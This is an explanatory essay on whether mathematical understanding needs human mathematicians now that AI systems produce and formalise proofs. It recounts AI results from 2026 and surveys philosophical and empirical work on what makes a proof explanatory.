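# Whether mathematics can keep its explanatory and cultural role without human mathematicians

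## What can machines now do in mathematics, and what else do mathematicians do?

Mathematicians settle questions about numbers, shapes, patterns and other abstract structures by proof, reasoning that shows a conclusion must follow from agreed assumptions. Computers took over sums decades ago and later helped with proofs that involve very many separate cases, but people still had to find the argument. In 2026 AI systems began to find arguments too, on problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to settle. Many mathematicians have replied that the main thing their subject gives people has always been understanding, not proofs, and that understanding needs a living community of experts.

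### Theorems, conjectures and programs that check proofs

A theorem is a statement that someone has proved. A famous example is Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers, which has a short proof. If you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one. The primes that do divide the result are therefore missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

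A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe or suspect to be true but have not proved. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, was one until November 2026. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and it places all the function's "non-trivial" zeros on a single line in the complex plane. This gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Computers had confirmed the first 12 trillion relevant cases (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*), but the hypothesis remained a conjecture because a single exception, or counterexample, among the remaining cases would have disproved it.

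Ordinary written proofs skip steps that an expert reader can fill in. A formal proof skips none: its author writes it in a computer language so that a program can check every step. Here is a very small one in Lean, the language most used for this in mathematics:

`theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The line names the theorem, states it, and gives the proof after the sign `:=`. Here the proof is `rfl`, which tells Lean to check that both sides work out to the same value. Lean is both a language for writing formal proofs and a proof assistant, a program that checks them. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013, and its users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on.

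Writing formal proofs by hand is slow. In autoformalisation, AI translates an ordinary written proof into a formal one. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that turned a long disproof of one of Paul Erdős's conjectures in geometry into 14,831 lines of Lean. The system assumed two older theorems without proving them, and the researchers checked its formal statements of both against the published sources by hand. A different AI system needed about 33,000 lines for the same disproof. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and roughly 13 million lines.

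Lean checks only the formal text of a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI had published that result both as a written proof and as a Lean proof, and the two did not correspond. In such a case the theorem can be secure even though no machine has checked the argument that people read.

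### From May to November 2026

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, but notes that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. AI models did not have similar success with research problems until the following spring.

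On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by Erdős mentioned above. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points arranged in a square grid give slightly more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the count never exceeds *n* to the power 1 + *o*(1), where *o*(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the model showed that for some fixed ε greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n* to the power 1 + ε unit distances, so the excess in the exponent does not shrink to zero. Several experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* thought that a proof of the conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample,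 since such proofs usually require new insights that apply to other problems.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was disproved next. It held that any polynomial map that passes a certain local test for reversibility can be undone by another polynomial map. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified it by the next morning.

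In August OpenAI followed with ten results on long-standing problems, including new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the computing needed to find all ten cost roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. In September the company announced its Navier–Stokes result, which showed that the equations can produce infinite values when an outside force acts on the fluid.

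On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, chosen from about 4,000 that its model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but four days after the release nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for frontier mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial product. One paper, which took more computation and was produced outside OpenAI's standard procedure, proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part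 above 7/8. This was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Later in October OpenAI also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain hard computations must take.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no accompanying paper. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof after four checks. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis was correct, and experts had vetted its wording. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not a weaker one. Several proof checkers, some written by outside contributors in other programming languages, also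 accepted the proof, which guards against a fault in Lean. Nobody has read the whole proof. That month Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force, with the written version still incomplete. On 24 November OpenAI determined the exact value of a constant that measures how hard it is to multiply matrices, a problem open since 1969.

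The most useful count of solved problems is in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were solved in the six months before early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. The figures also bear on the worry about counterexamples, which made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the results people had produced over the past decade. Pagel separately counted solutions to problems on Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and found about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI.

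Both counts measure fame, which only roughly matches importance. Some problems turn up in many papers because other results depend on them, others because they are easy to state. Still, a list of already posed questions is hard to pad, unlike a count of papers. In August the evaluation group METR called the rate of solving listed problems a crude metric in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). It also noted that preprint submissions had doubled in some areas of mathematics in under a year, and that no one could say what the extra work was worth. Solved problems are also only one part of what mathematicians produce.

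### The rest of the job

Hampshire (2026), a young mathematician, points out in the anguished essay *The Dark Night of Mathematics* that universities pay mathematicians to teach, review papers and attend conferences, but that "all of that better result in some damn good theorems". So the rest of the job has always depended on theorem-proving for its funding. That other work is still substantial, and AI systems already do some of each part of it.

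Mathematicians also choose which questions to work on. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of problems Erdős left behind. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025 the site moved 111 problems from "open" to "solved", though some of those solutions were years old and had gone unnoticed. AI has mostly worked from lists like this one, but there are signs that it can do more. Before the full proof, an unreleased version of Claude improved a decades-old partial result on the Riemann hypothesis by coordinating about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Axios' *AI is changing math* that this was interesting research, as opposed to solving problems that people feed in. Anthropic's staff had still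 picked the target when they asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it.

Making definitions is less visible work, but it shapes everything that follows. Mathematicians define "prime" to exclude 1, for example, so that every whole number above 1 breaks into primes in exactly one way. A bad definition can ruin a theorem by making it trivially true, which is why the people checking the Riemann proof compared its definitions with Mathlib's. AI systems now write definitions in bulk whenever they formalise something that Mathlib lacks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran an independent checker over the proof, and it went through 1,484,729 declarations, which in Lean include both definitions and theorems. We don't yet know which of these declarations other mathematicians will want to reuse.

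New proofs are often long and clumsy, and mathematicians spend much of their effort simplifying them, extracting their ideas and connecting them to what people already know. A group of mathematicians did this for the unit-distance result within weeks, and *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) gives a shorter and somewhat more general version of the machine's argument. Old proofs need this work too. Students at the California Institute of Technology had planned a "Mathathon" in which teams would use AI to attack open problems. After thousands of people signed a letter of protest, the two sides agreed to look for new proofs of old results instead, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts. One candidate is a 1963 proof that runs to more than 250 pages and fills an entire issue of a journal. AI can also help explain proofs. Rubinstein used Claude and two other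 AI tools to write a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, which he still describes as a work in progress. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements, none of which it proves outright.

Teaching is the part of the job that many mathematicians care about most. Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, writes in *Slow Maths* that for her it meant passing on a taste for critical thinking and the joy of discovery along with the mathematics. Chatbots will explain a textbook theorem at any hour, and Rubinstein's guide was in effect a course that machines helped him write for himself. Gallagher also describes how the same tools gradually entered research. Colleagues first asked ChatGPT to check a bibliography or tidy a paragraph, then to do a calculation, and then to work out which calculation to do. She compares this to doping in sport.

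Outside theorem-proving, AI has advanced fastest in refereeing, which means reading a colleague's proof closely enough to vouch for it. This can take months. On the day the Riemann proof appeared, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after posting it Vakil added that several readers using AI models had reported problems. Some mathematicians now use AI at nearly every stage of a paper. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026), which is about choosing points with no two exactly one unit apart, credits Claude in its acknowledgements with a key observation, the write-up and the Lean formalisation, and OpenAI's GPT with auditing the manuscript.

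Mathematicians also advise people in other fields. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026), who writes papers in pure mathematics, says he spent much of the past decade in conversation with biologists, physicists and computer scientists, mostly listening. He found the barriers far higher with biology than with physics or computer science, because its training, incentives and language have so little in common with those of mathematics. AI has started to advise researchers too. Pagel reports that in November the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity after months of close work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

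### The argument under examination

The mathematicians' reply, which several public declarations repeated during 2026, contains three claims. One is that only people who practise mathematics have, and can give to others, the understanding that lets a person explain a result, adapt it and see what follows from it. On this view, a certified proof that nobody has worked through establishes that a statement is true without anyone knowing why.

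Another claim is that much of what an expert knows is not in any book, and that people learn it by doing research alongside other researchers. On this view, if people stop doing research, there will soon be nobody left to train the next experts.

The remaining claim is that mathematical ideas reach classrooms, other sciences and the wider culture because mathematicians teach, write and talk to outsiders. Without mathematicians, the argument goes, new results would sit unread in archives.

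Any of these could fail while the others hold. For instance, AI might explain proofs well enough for people to understand them and still leave nobody with a reason to spend ten years becoming an expert.

Whether technology would suffer is a separate question, since an engineer can use a formula without caring who understands it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expected that if human mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 solutions, they would do new things with them, some of practical value, unless people were content to let AI do the understanding and the applying as well.

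## What is mathematical understanding?

Mathematicians were saying that understanding matters more than theorems long before machines could prove results that interested them. They most often quote William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Thurston, an American geometer and Fields medalist, was answering his colleagues Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted mathematicians to separate speculation from proof more openly. He thought they had begun with the wrong question. Asking how mathematicians prove theorems, he wrote, assumes that there is one settled practice of proof and that progress consists of proving theorems. He preferred to ask, "How do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?"

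He admitted that this sounds almost circular, and he didn't define understanding. In his example, people new to computers often print out something like the first 10,000 primes, then discover that they have no use for the list because they wanted to understand something.

### Seven ways to think about a derivative

Thurston's main example was the derivative, which measures how fast the value of a function changes. The function *x*², for instance, has derivative 6 at *x* = 3. He listed seven ways in which people think about derivatives, and for this function they come out as follows:

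- Infinitesimal: if *x* moves a tiny distance from 3, *x*² changes by six times that distance.
- Symbolic: a rule turns *x*² into 2*x*, which is 6 when *x* is 3.
- Logical: for every tolerance ε there is a distance δ such that, whenever *x* is within δ of 3 but not equal to it, (*x*² − 9)/(*x* − 3) is within ε of 6.
- Geometric: the line that touches the curve at *x* = 3 has slope 6.
- Rate: a car that has gone *t*² metres after *t* seconds is moving at 6 metres per second when *t* is 3.
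- Approximation: near 3, the best straight-line substitute for *x*² is 9 + 6(*x* − 3). For 3.01 this gives 9.06, and the true square is 9.0601.
- Microscopic: the more you magnify the curve near *x* = 3, the more it looks like a straight line of slope 6.

Thurston's list gives ways of thinking about the derivative rather than rival definitions. He observed that the differences between them start to disappear once they are all translated into precise formal language. He remembered learning each one as something new and then having to reconcile it with the others. The list could go on indefinitely. To show how one person's clear mental image can intimidate another, he included a later entry, number 37, that describes the derivative in the vocabulary of advanced geometry.

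A student who knows only the symbolic rule for finding derivatives can pass an examination without seeing why the derivative is zero at the top of a smooth hill. Someone who can also picture the derivative as a slope sees why at once. People who can picture the same thing in several ways have more ways to explain a result, adapt it and see what follows from it.

Jaffe and Quinn were not persuaded by Thurston's essay. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they said that understanding comes on many levels, that Thurston had described the one a teacher might want to instil in students, and that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about inferring what others need from his own experience. *As Thurston Says*, a study of how later writers have used the essay, complains that scholars have cited it hundreds of times, while equally distinguished mathematicians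 who work with digital technology describe a very different practice. The essay is therefore good evidence of how Thurston thought, but weaker evidence of how mathematicians in general think.

### One theorem, two proofs

A simple theorem shows the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing why. The first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². For example, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

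One way to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² is by induction. The claim holds for *n* = 1, because 1 = 1². Now suppose it holds for some number *k*, so that the first *k* odd numbers add up to *k*². The next odd number is 2*k* + 1, so the first *k* + 1 odd numbers add up to *k*² + 2*k* + 1, which equals (*k* + 1)². So whenever the claim holds for one number, it holds for the next. Since it holds for 1, it holds for every positive whole number.

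The other proof uses dots. Begin with a single dot and put three more around it in an L shape, and you have a 2 by 2 square. An L of five dots around that makes a 3 by 3 square. Here each digit marks a dot and gives the number of the border to which the dot belongs:

```
4 4 4 4
3 3 3 4
2 2 3 4
1 2 3 4
```

A square with *k* dots on each side needs *k* more along the top, *k* along the right edge and one in the corner to reach the next size. That is 2*k* + 1 dots, the next odd number, so adding the odd numbers in order builds one square after another.

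Both proofs are complete, and the dots make the theorem no more certain than the algebra did. But the induction starts from the formula *n*², which somebody must already have guessed, while the dots produce it. The dots also show why odd numbers, and not some other sequence, add up to squares. The same idea works for other sums. If you begin with a row of two dots, each new border has an even number of dots and the shapes are rectangles, so the first *n* even numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1). If you build cubes out of blocks, going from side *k* to side *k* + 1 takes 3*k*² + 3*k* + 1 new blocks, so the running totals of 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on must be perfect cubes. For example, 1 + 7 + 19 = 27.

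A sceptic can reply that the algebra contains all of this too. Both proofs rest on the fact that *k*² and (*k* + 1)² differ by 2*k* + 1, and a reader who thinks hard about that fact can find the rectangles and cubes without drawing anything. So the dots may explain more only because most people are better at seeing than at calculating. Philosophers disagree about this.

### What makes a proof explanatory?

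An explanatory proof shows why a statement is true, not only that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) traces this distinction to Aristotle, who separated demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". The distinction also shows up in mathematical practice, since mathematicians keep looking for new proofs of theorems they already know. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) infers from this that they must value a proof for more than certifying that a theorem is true. It has been difficult to say what makes a proof explanatory, and each of the main proposals has run into problems.

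Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a "characterising property", which singles out an object within its family, and that the reader must be able to see how the theorem changes when a different object takes its place. One of his examples is the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. If it were a fraction *a*/*b*, then *a*² would equal 2*b*². The prime factorisation of a square always contains an even number of 2s, so *a*² has an even number and 2*b*² has an odd number, which means the two can't be equal. The same argument works for the square root of 3 if we count 3s instead. It fails for 4, as it should, because the square root of 4 is a whole number.

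*Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) recounts two later challenges to Steiner's account. Michael Resnik and David Kushner gave a proof that fails Steiner's test, though in their view nobody who understands it would still ask why the theorem is true. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu then objected that both sides were relying on their own intuitions. They challenged Steiner's account using a proof by the mathematician Alfred Pringsheim, who had said that it gave the true reason for the result.

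Philip Kitcher looked at whole bodies of mathematics instead of single proofs. On his view, we explain by deriving as many results as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, and a proof explains if it follows one of those patterns. The growing borders fit this account well, since one idea covers squares, rectangles and cubes. But a pattern can unify a great deal without enlightening anyone. In one branch of geometry, mathematicians can prove a statement for the ordinary real numbers by any means they like, and a general theorem then carries it over to every number system of a certain kind. Few methods unify more, but Gregory Brumfiel refused to use this one anywhere in his 1979 book on the subject, because such proofs "might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it". Mancosu and Hafner later used this case against Kitcher. It also matters for AI, because a program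 that settled every problem of some type by one uniform routine would unify the results very well, whether or not it explained them.

Marc Lange argues that when a theorem has a striking feature, a proof explains it by tracing that feature to a similar one in the problem itself. The totals of odd numbers are strikingly square, and the dots get them from an actual square. Lange also argues that proofs by induction never explain the theorems they prove. Ordinary induction begins at 1 and works upwards. But you could also begin at 5, check that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25, and work both upwards and downwards, since taking the last odd number, 2*k* − 1, away from *k*² leaves (*k* − 1)². If the ordinary version explained the theorem, the case of 1 would help explain the case of 5. The version that begins at 5 would then explain the theorem too, and the case of 5 would help explain the case of 1. Explanations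 shouldn't run in a circle, so Lange concludes that neither version explains the theorem. Alan Baker replied that the two versions need not be equally explanatory, and Miguel Hoeltje and colleagues denied Lange's assumption that a general statement explains its own instances. A simpler worry about Lange's account of explanatory proofs is that readers may disagree about which features are striking.

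### Understanding as something a person does

Other philosophers begin with the person who reads the proof. Jeremy Avigad treats understanding as a set of abilities, which an essay in the Boston Review sums up as those that let someone reason successfully in mathematics. A person understands the theorem about odd numbers if they can find the version for even numbers, spot a mistake in a bad proof of it, and recognise when it would help with another problem. These abilities can be tested, which is a great advantage, but it is hard to say which ones should count. With a short list, a student who applies rules by rote may qualify, but a list of everything that someone with understanding can do no longer explains what understanding is.

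According to Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, a reader understands a proof by reconstructing the plan behind it. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) quotes their definition of a plan as "an ordered tree whose nodes are proving intentions". The root is the intention to prove the theorem, and each intention branches into the smaller ones that would achieve it. For the induction above, the root is the intention to prove the formula for every *n*. Its two branches are checking the first case and showing that each case gives the next. The second branch divides into adding 2*k* + 1 and recognising the total as a square.

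That tree is easy to grasp, but a reader can reconstruct all of it and still have no idea why the totals should be squares. Hamami and Morris give a convincing account of understanding a proof, but a person can understand a proof in their sense without understanding the theorem. It is also unclear what their account implies about a proof that a machine has found by a long search, with no such plan behind it, though perhaps a reader could supply one afterwards. Morris (2020), in *Motivated proofs*, concedes that there is little consensus about what an explanatory proof is, and that mathematicians and philosophers have vastly different intuitions about which proofs qualify.

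### What mathematicians say when researchers ask them

Most of this philosophy relies on readers to agree that a given example does or doesn't explain. Inglis and Aberdein doubted that mathematicians agree so readily. They showed 112 of them a proof that any finite set of points not all on one line has a line through exactly two of them. The proof came from a well-known collection of especially beautiful ones. The mathematicians rated how well each of 20 adjectives described it, and they disagreed widely about its beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness. About 60% rated its beauty below the middle of the scale, though the collection's editors had called it "simply the best". Neither career stage nor field (pure or applied) predicted who would like it.

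"Explanatory" was not among the 20 adjectives. Inglis and Aberdein had found earlier that mathematicians tend to call a proof explanatory when they also find it useful, precise and not too intricate, and they inferred that people would disagree about explanation too. Their argument was indirect, and a more direct study suggested the opposite.

In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (2021), Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues asked 38 research mathematicians, 16 in Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University in New Jersey, to compare nine proofs that if *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 = 2*x* − 2, then *x* is 1 or 4. Each mathematician saw 20 random pairs of proofs and chose the one in each pair that better explained why the result holds, with instructions to ignore how any particular audience might receive it. The researchers used the 760 choices to estimate a score β for each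 proof, using a standard model in which a judge prefers proof *i* to proof *j* with probability e^β*i* / (e^β*i* + e^β*j*).

| Proof | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Factorises the equation in ordinary prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | Simply states the factorisation | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces *x* by *y* + 1 to simplify the equation | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
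| Contrapositive | Shows that no other *x* satisfies the equation | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Gives the elementary argument in much more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | Finds the solutions with a tool from calculus | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube of side *x* into a block | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Approximates the solutions by computer | −2.70 |

The mathematicians agreed closely. When the researchers repeatedly split them into two halves and compared the halves' scores, the average correlation was 0.947, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is awkward for Lange, who holds that it makes no sense to ask for an explanation, beyond a proof, of a result with no noteworthy feature. These mathematicians had no trouble comparing explanations of a very plain result.

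The visual proof ranked second from last, so if the dots explain the theorem about odd numbers, it can't be merely because they form a picture. The elementary and two-column proofs contain the same argument, but based on the scores, a judge would prefer the elementary one about 85% of the time. The mathematicians were therefore not judging the underlying argument alone, even though the researchers had asked them to disregard the audience. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail in the two-column proof got in the way for expert readers. If they are right, a formal proof, which includes every step, would be at a disadvantage with such readers.

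All nine proofs use algebra that any mathematician knows, and the researchers expect less agreement about harder or more specialised work. Nobody has run the same experiment using proofs of research results that are long enough to make people struggle.

Steiner wrote that mathematicians routinely distinguish proofs that explain from proofs that merely demonstrate, but Resnik and Kushner wrote that mathematicians rarely describe themselves as explaining. To estimate how often mathematicians discuss explanation in their papers, D'Alessandro (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice*, gave a random sample of 5,000 papers to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked it to pick out passages about why a result holds, then discard the weak ones. He estimates that about 3% of the papers contain a clear claim of this kind, or about 12% if borderline cases count. These percentages depend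 on Gemini's selection and on D'Alessandro's rough estimate of the quality of that selection.

Even so, the figures are low for a profession that says its product is understanding. Thurston's essay suggests one reason. He noted that a specialist can often convey a new proof to another in minutes, with gestures and drawings, while a talk on it takes an hour and the paper takes 15 or 20 pages. People translate their ideas into symbols and logic to write them down, and much of the explaining may happen before that.

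### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians have already argued at length about a proof that nobody could grasp in full. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any flat map if regions that share a border must differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that had taken four years and 1,200 hours of computing. It supposes that some map needs a fifth colour and considers the smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. A computer then confirmed, one arrangement at a time, that any map containing that arrangement can be reduced to a smaller map, and that any four-colouring of the smaller map leads to a four-colouring of the original. The smaller map must have a four-colouring, because the original was supposed to be the smallest map without one,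 so no map needs a fifth colour.

The British mathematician Frank Bonsall considered personal understanding the essential element of a proof, and complained that it is impossible if "part of the argument is hidden away in a box". Accounts differ on how many people thought the proof might be wrong. Thurston believed that the controversy had little to do with such doubts, and the Boston Review essay agrees. But Yu (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, recalls that mathematicians at the time also worried about bugs in the program.

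The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko drew the most radical conclusion from the four colour proof, arguing in 1979 that accepting it changed the meaning of "proof" and let experimental evidence into mathematics. Mathematicians, he said, had always expected a proof to be convincing, formalisable and *surveyable*, meaning that a person could check it from beginning to end. No one had surveyed the four colour proof or could do so. People believed the theorem because they trusted a computer, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose colleagues trust him so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in their proofs.

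Georges Gonthier later produced a formal proof of the four color theorem, which a proof assistant checked. This greatly reduced the worry about bugs, since the program readers have to trust is now small, general-purpose and well tested. Tymoczko's point still holds, because nobody can survey the formal proof either. Bonsall's also holds, because the more careful check gave people better grounds for believing the theorem but didn't help them understand it.

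### In a text, a person or a community

Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from disagreement about where understanding is found. Steiner and Kitcher place it in the text, arguing that a proof explains or fails to explain because of what it contains, whoever reads it. If they are right, a machine can write an explanatory proof as well as a person can, and researchers can measure how close its proofs come to being explanatory.

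Two recent studies measure machine proofs as texts. A proof can be much shorter if it proves a helper result once and cites it wherever it is needed. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found that AI-written formal proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, compared with 73% for Lean's library, Mathlib. When Aryal left out proofs that call on automatic tools, the gap narrowed to 55% against 86%. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that AI proofs rely on results from further back, at an average distance of 111.2 compared with 86.3 in human proofs. They also tend to rebuild an argument from basic facts where a person would cite a familiar theorem, which the paper predicts will make them harder to read. Neither study tested readers, and Mathlib is a demanding comparison because its contributors polish their work. But if these faults lie in the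 text, engineers can presumably train AI systems to avoid them.

Avigad, and Hamami and Morris, treat understanding as something people have. On this view, a text can at most help a reader acquire an ability or reconstruct a plan, and the same proof may explain the theorem to one reader and baffle another. The preference for the elementary proof over the two-column one fits this view better than it fits a purely textual account. An unread proof then gives nobody any understanding, however elegant it is. Whether AI can explain the proof to people is a separate question. If understanding is simply a set of abilities, nothing in the definition restricts it to human beings, which the view's human-centred supporters may not welcome. An AI system that can explain a theorem, adapt it and draw consequences from it would count as understanding it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the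 Age of AI*, calls the possibility of machine understanding a real question and deliberately leaves it aside.

Thurston went further and argued that communities hold much of mathematical knowledge. As a student he was suspicious of results that everyone cited and nobody seemed to have written down. When he asked about them, people could explain them or send him to someone who could. He concluded that the knowledge was held in people's minds and in the "social fabric" of the group, with documents in a supporting role. His later experience with foliations, a field that researchers left after he had proved its main theorems, supported this view. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes him as writing that "mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding". Collas adds that a community's grasp of an idea is not the sum of what its members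 individually grasp.

If this is right, mathematicians have a lot left to do once a machine has a correct proof. Tao (2026) describes the remaining work in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. People must verify the result and communicate it clearly, the community must digest and accept it, and eventually someone must work it into the standard theory of the field, replacing its first proof with what Tao calls the right one. He thinks this last stage is the slowest, the most valuable, and the hardest for AI to speed up.

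*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) takes the same idea to an extreme, maintaining that a sound AI-generated proof has value only so far as it contributes to the shared activity of mathematicians, by prompting them to new ideas as a colleague's work would. That is too strong. Mathematicians had proved many theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and the machine proof made all of them unconditional. It would have done so even if no one had ever read it. A more moderate version holds that much of a proof's value comes only when people take it up, which leaves room for proofs by machines. An AI system might even take part in the group's conversation, and ruling that out would require a separate argument that only people can be members.

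### Why should people be the ones who understand?

In *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*, a short note from August 2025, the Weizmann Institute computer scientist Oded Goldreich argues that asking whether machines can prove theorems better than people treats people as tools for producing theorems. For a humanist, he writes, people are the aim and not the means, and making them understand theorems is worth doing for its own sake. On this view, mathematics would lose its purpose if machines did all the understanding, however many theorems they produced.

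Goldreich distinguishes two uses of a proof, to convince us that a claim is true and to help us understand it. Sometimes we only need to be convinced. Nobody wants to understand why the square root of 5 is about 2.236, and we are happy to take the number from a computer. With theorems, he says, we always want to understand. In response to complaints about the proof of the four colour theorem, he says that a mathematician may reasonably call the proof uninteresting because it teaches nothing, but that it is a mistake to claim that nobody can be convinced by a proof without understanding it. All of us, mathematicians included, rely on claims we don't understand.

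He does not oppose AI. He thinks provers may find their proofs however they like, so long as others can check and understand them, and he welcomes better tools that would leave people freer to concentrate on understanding. But his case depends on valuing understanding, so it won't persuade someone who mainly wants to know which statements are true. He also overstates it by claiming that mathematicians always want to understand a theorem, since he himself remarks that most of them use results they don't really understand.

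Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argued the opposite in September 2026, in a reply reproduced in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He was answering a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, signed by thousands of other mathematicians, that rests on much the same view as Goldreich's note. Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has kept changing, from geometric construction to symbolic calculation, then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. He sees AI as the next step. Some accepted proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups (the basic building blocks of symmetry), already run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Since mathematicians already build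 on theorems they haven't digested, he argues, verified machine proofs only add to what they can use. He calls understanding a luxury in some sense, and points out that navigators once needed great skill to find their longitude, whereas we now use GPS and don't miss that skill.

The comparison with GPS doesn't help him much, because someone who uses GPS only wants to know where they are, and a machine can tell them that. By Goldreich's distinction, being convinced is enough in that case. The dispute is about whether it is also enough for theorems.

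Nguyen's history is sound, but people on the other side accept it too. Schwer (2025), in *The meaning of doing mathematics*, tells much the same story, from Euclid to proof assistants, and expects standards of proof to change again. She still concludes that true statements nobody understands are useless. These views are consistent because standards can change a great deal while people still have to do the understanding.

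The point about undigested theorems is harder to answer, because mathematicians do rely on one another in this way. But normally someone has understood the theorem they borrow, and they can ask that person about it, as the young Thurston did. This is true even of the classification of finite simple groups, where different specialists understood different parts. If no one has read a machine proof, there is nobody to ask until somebody works through it.

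## Do people come to understand the proofs that machines find?

Mathematicians use the word "digestion" for working through a proof until people understand it. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treats it as the last of three parts of solving a problem. People or machines generate a proof and check that it is correct, and then people digest it.

In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu describes a May 2026 talk in which Tao distinguished generating and checking proofs from digesting them. Generating and checking are suitable for AI because they have a clear goal, which is to settle whether a statement is true. Digestion is about what people have learned, and Tao called it "subjective and human-paced".

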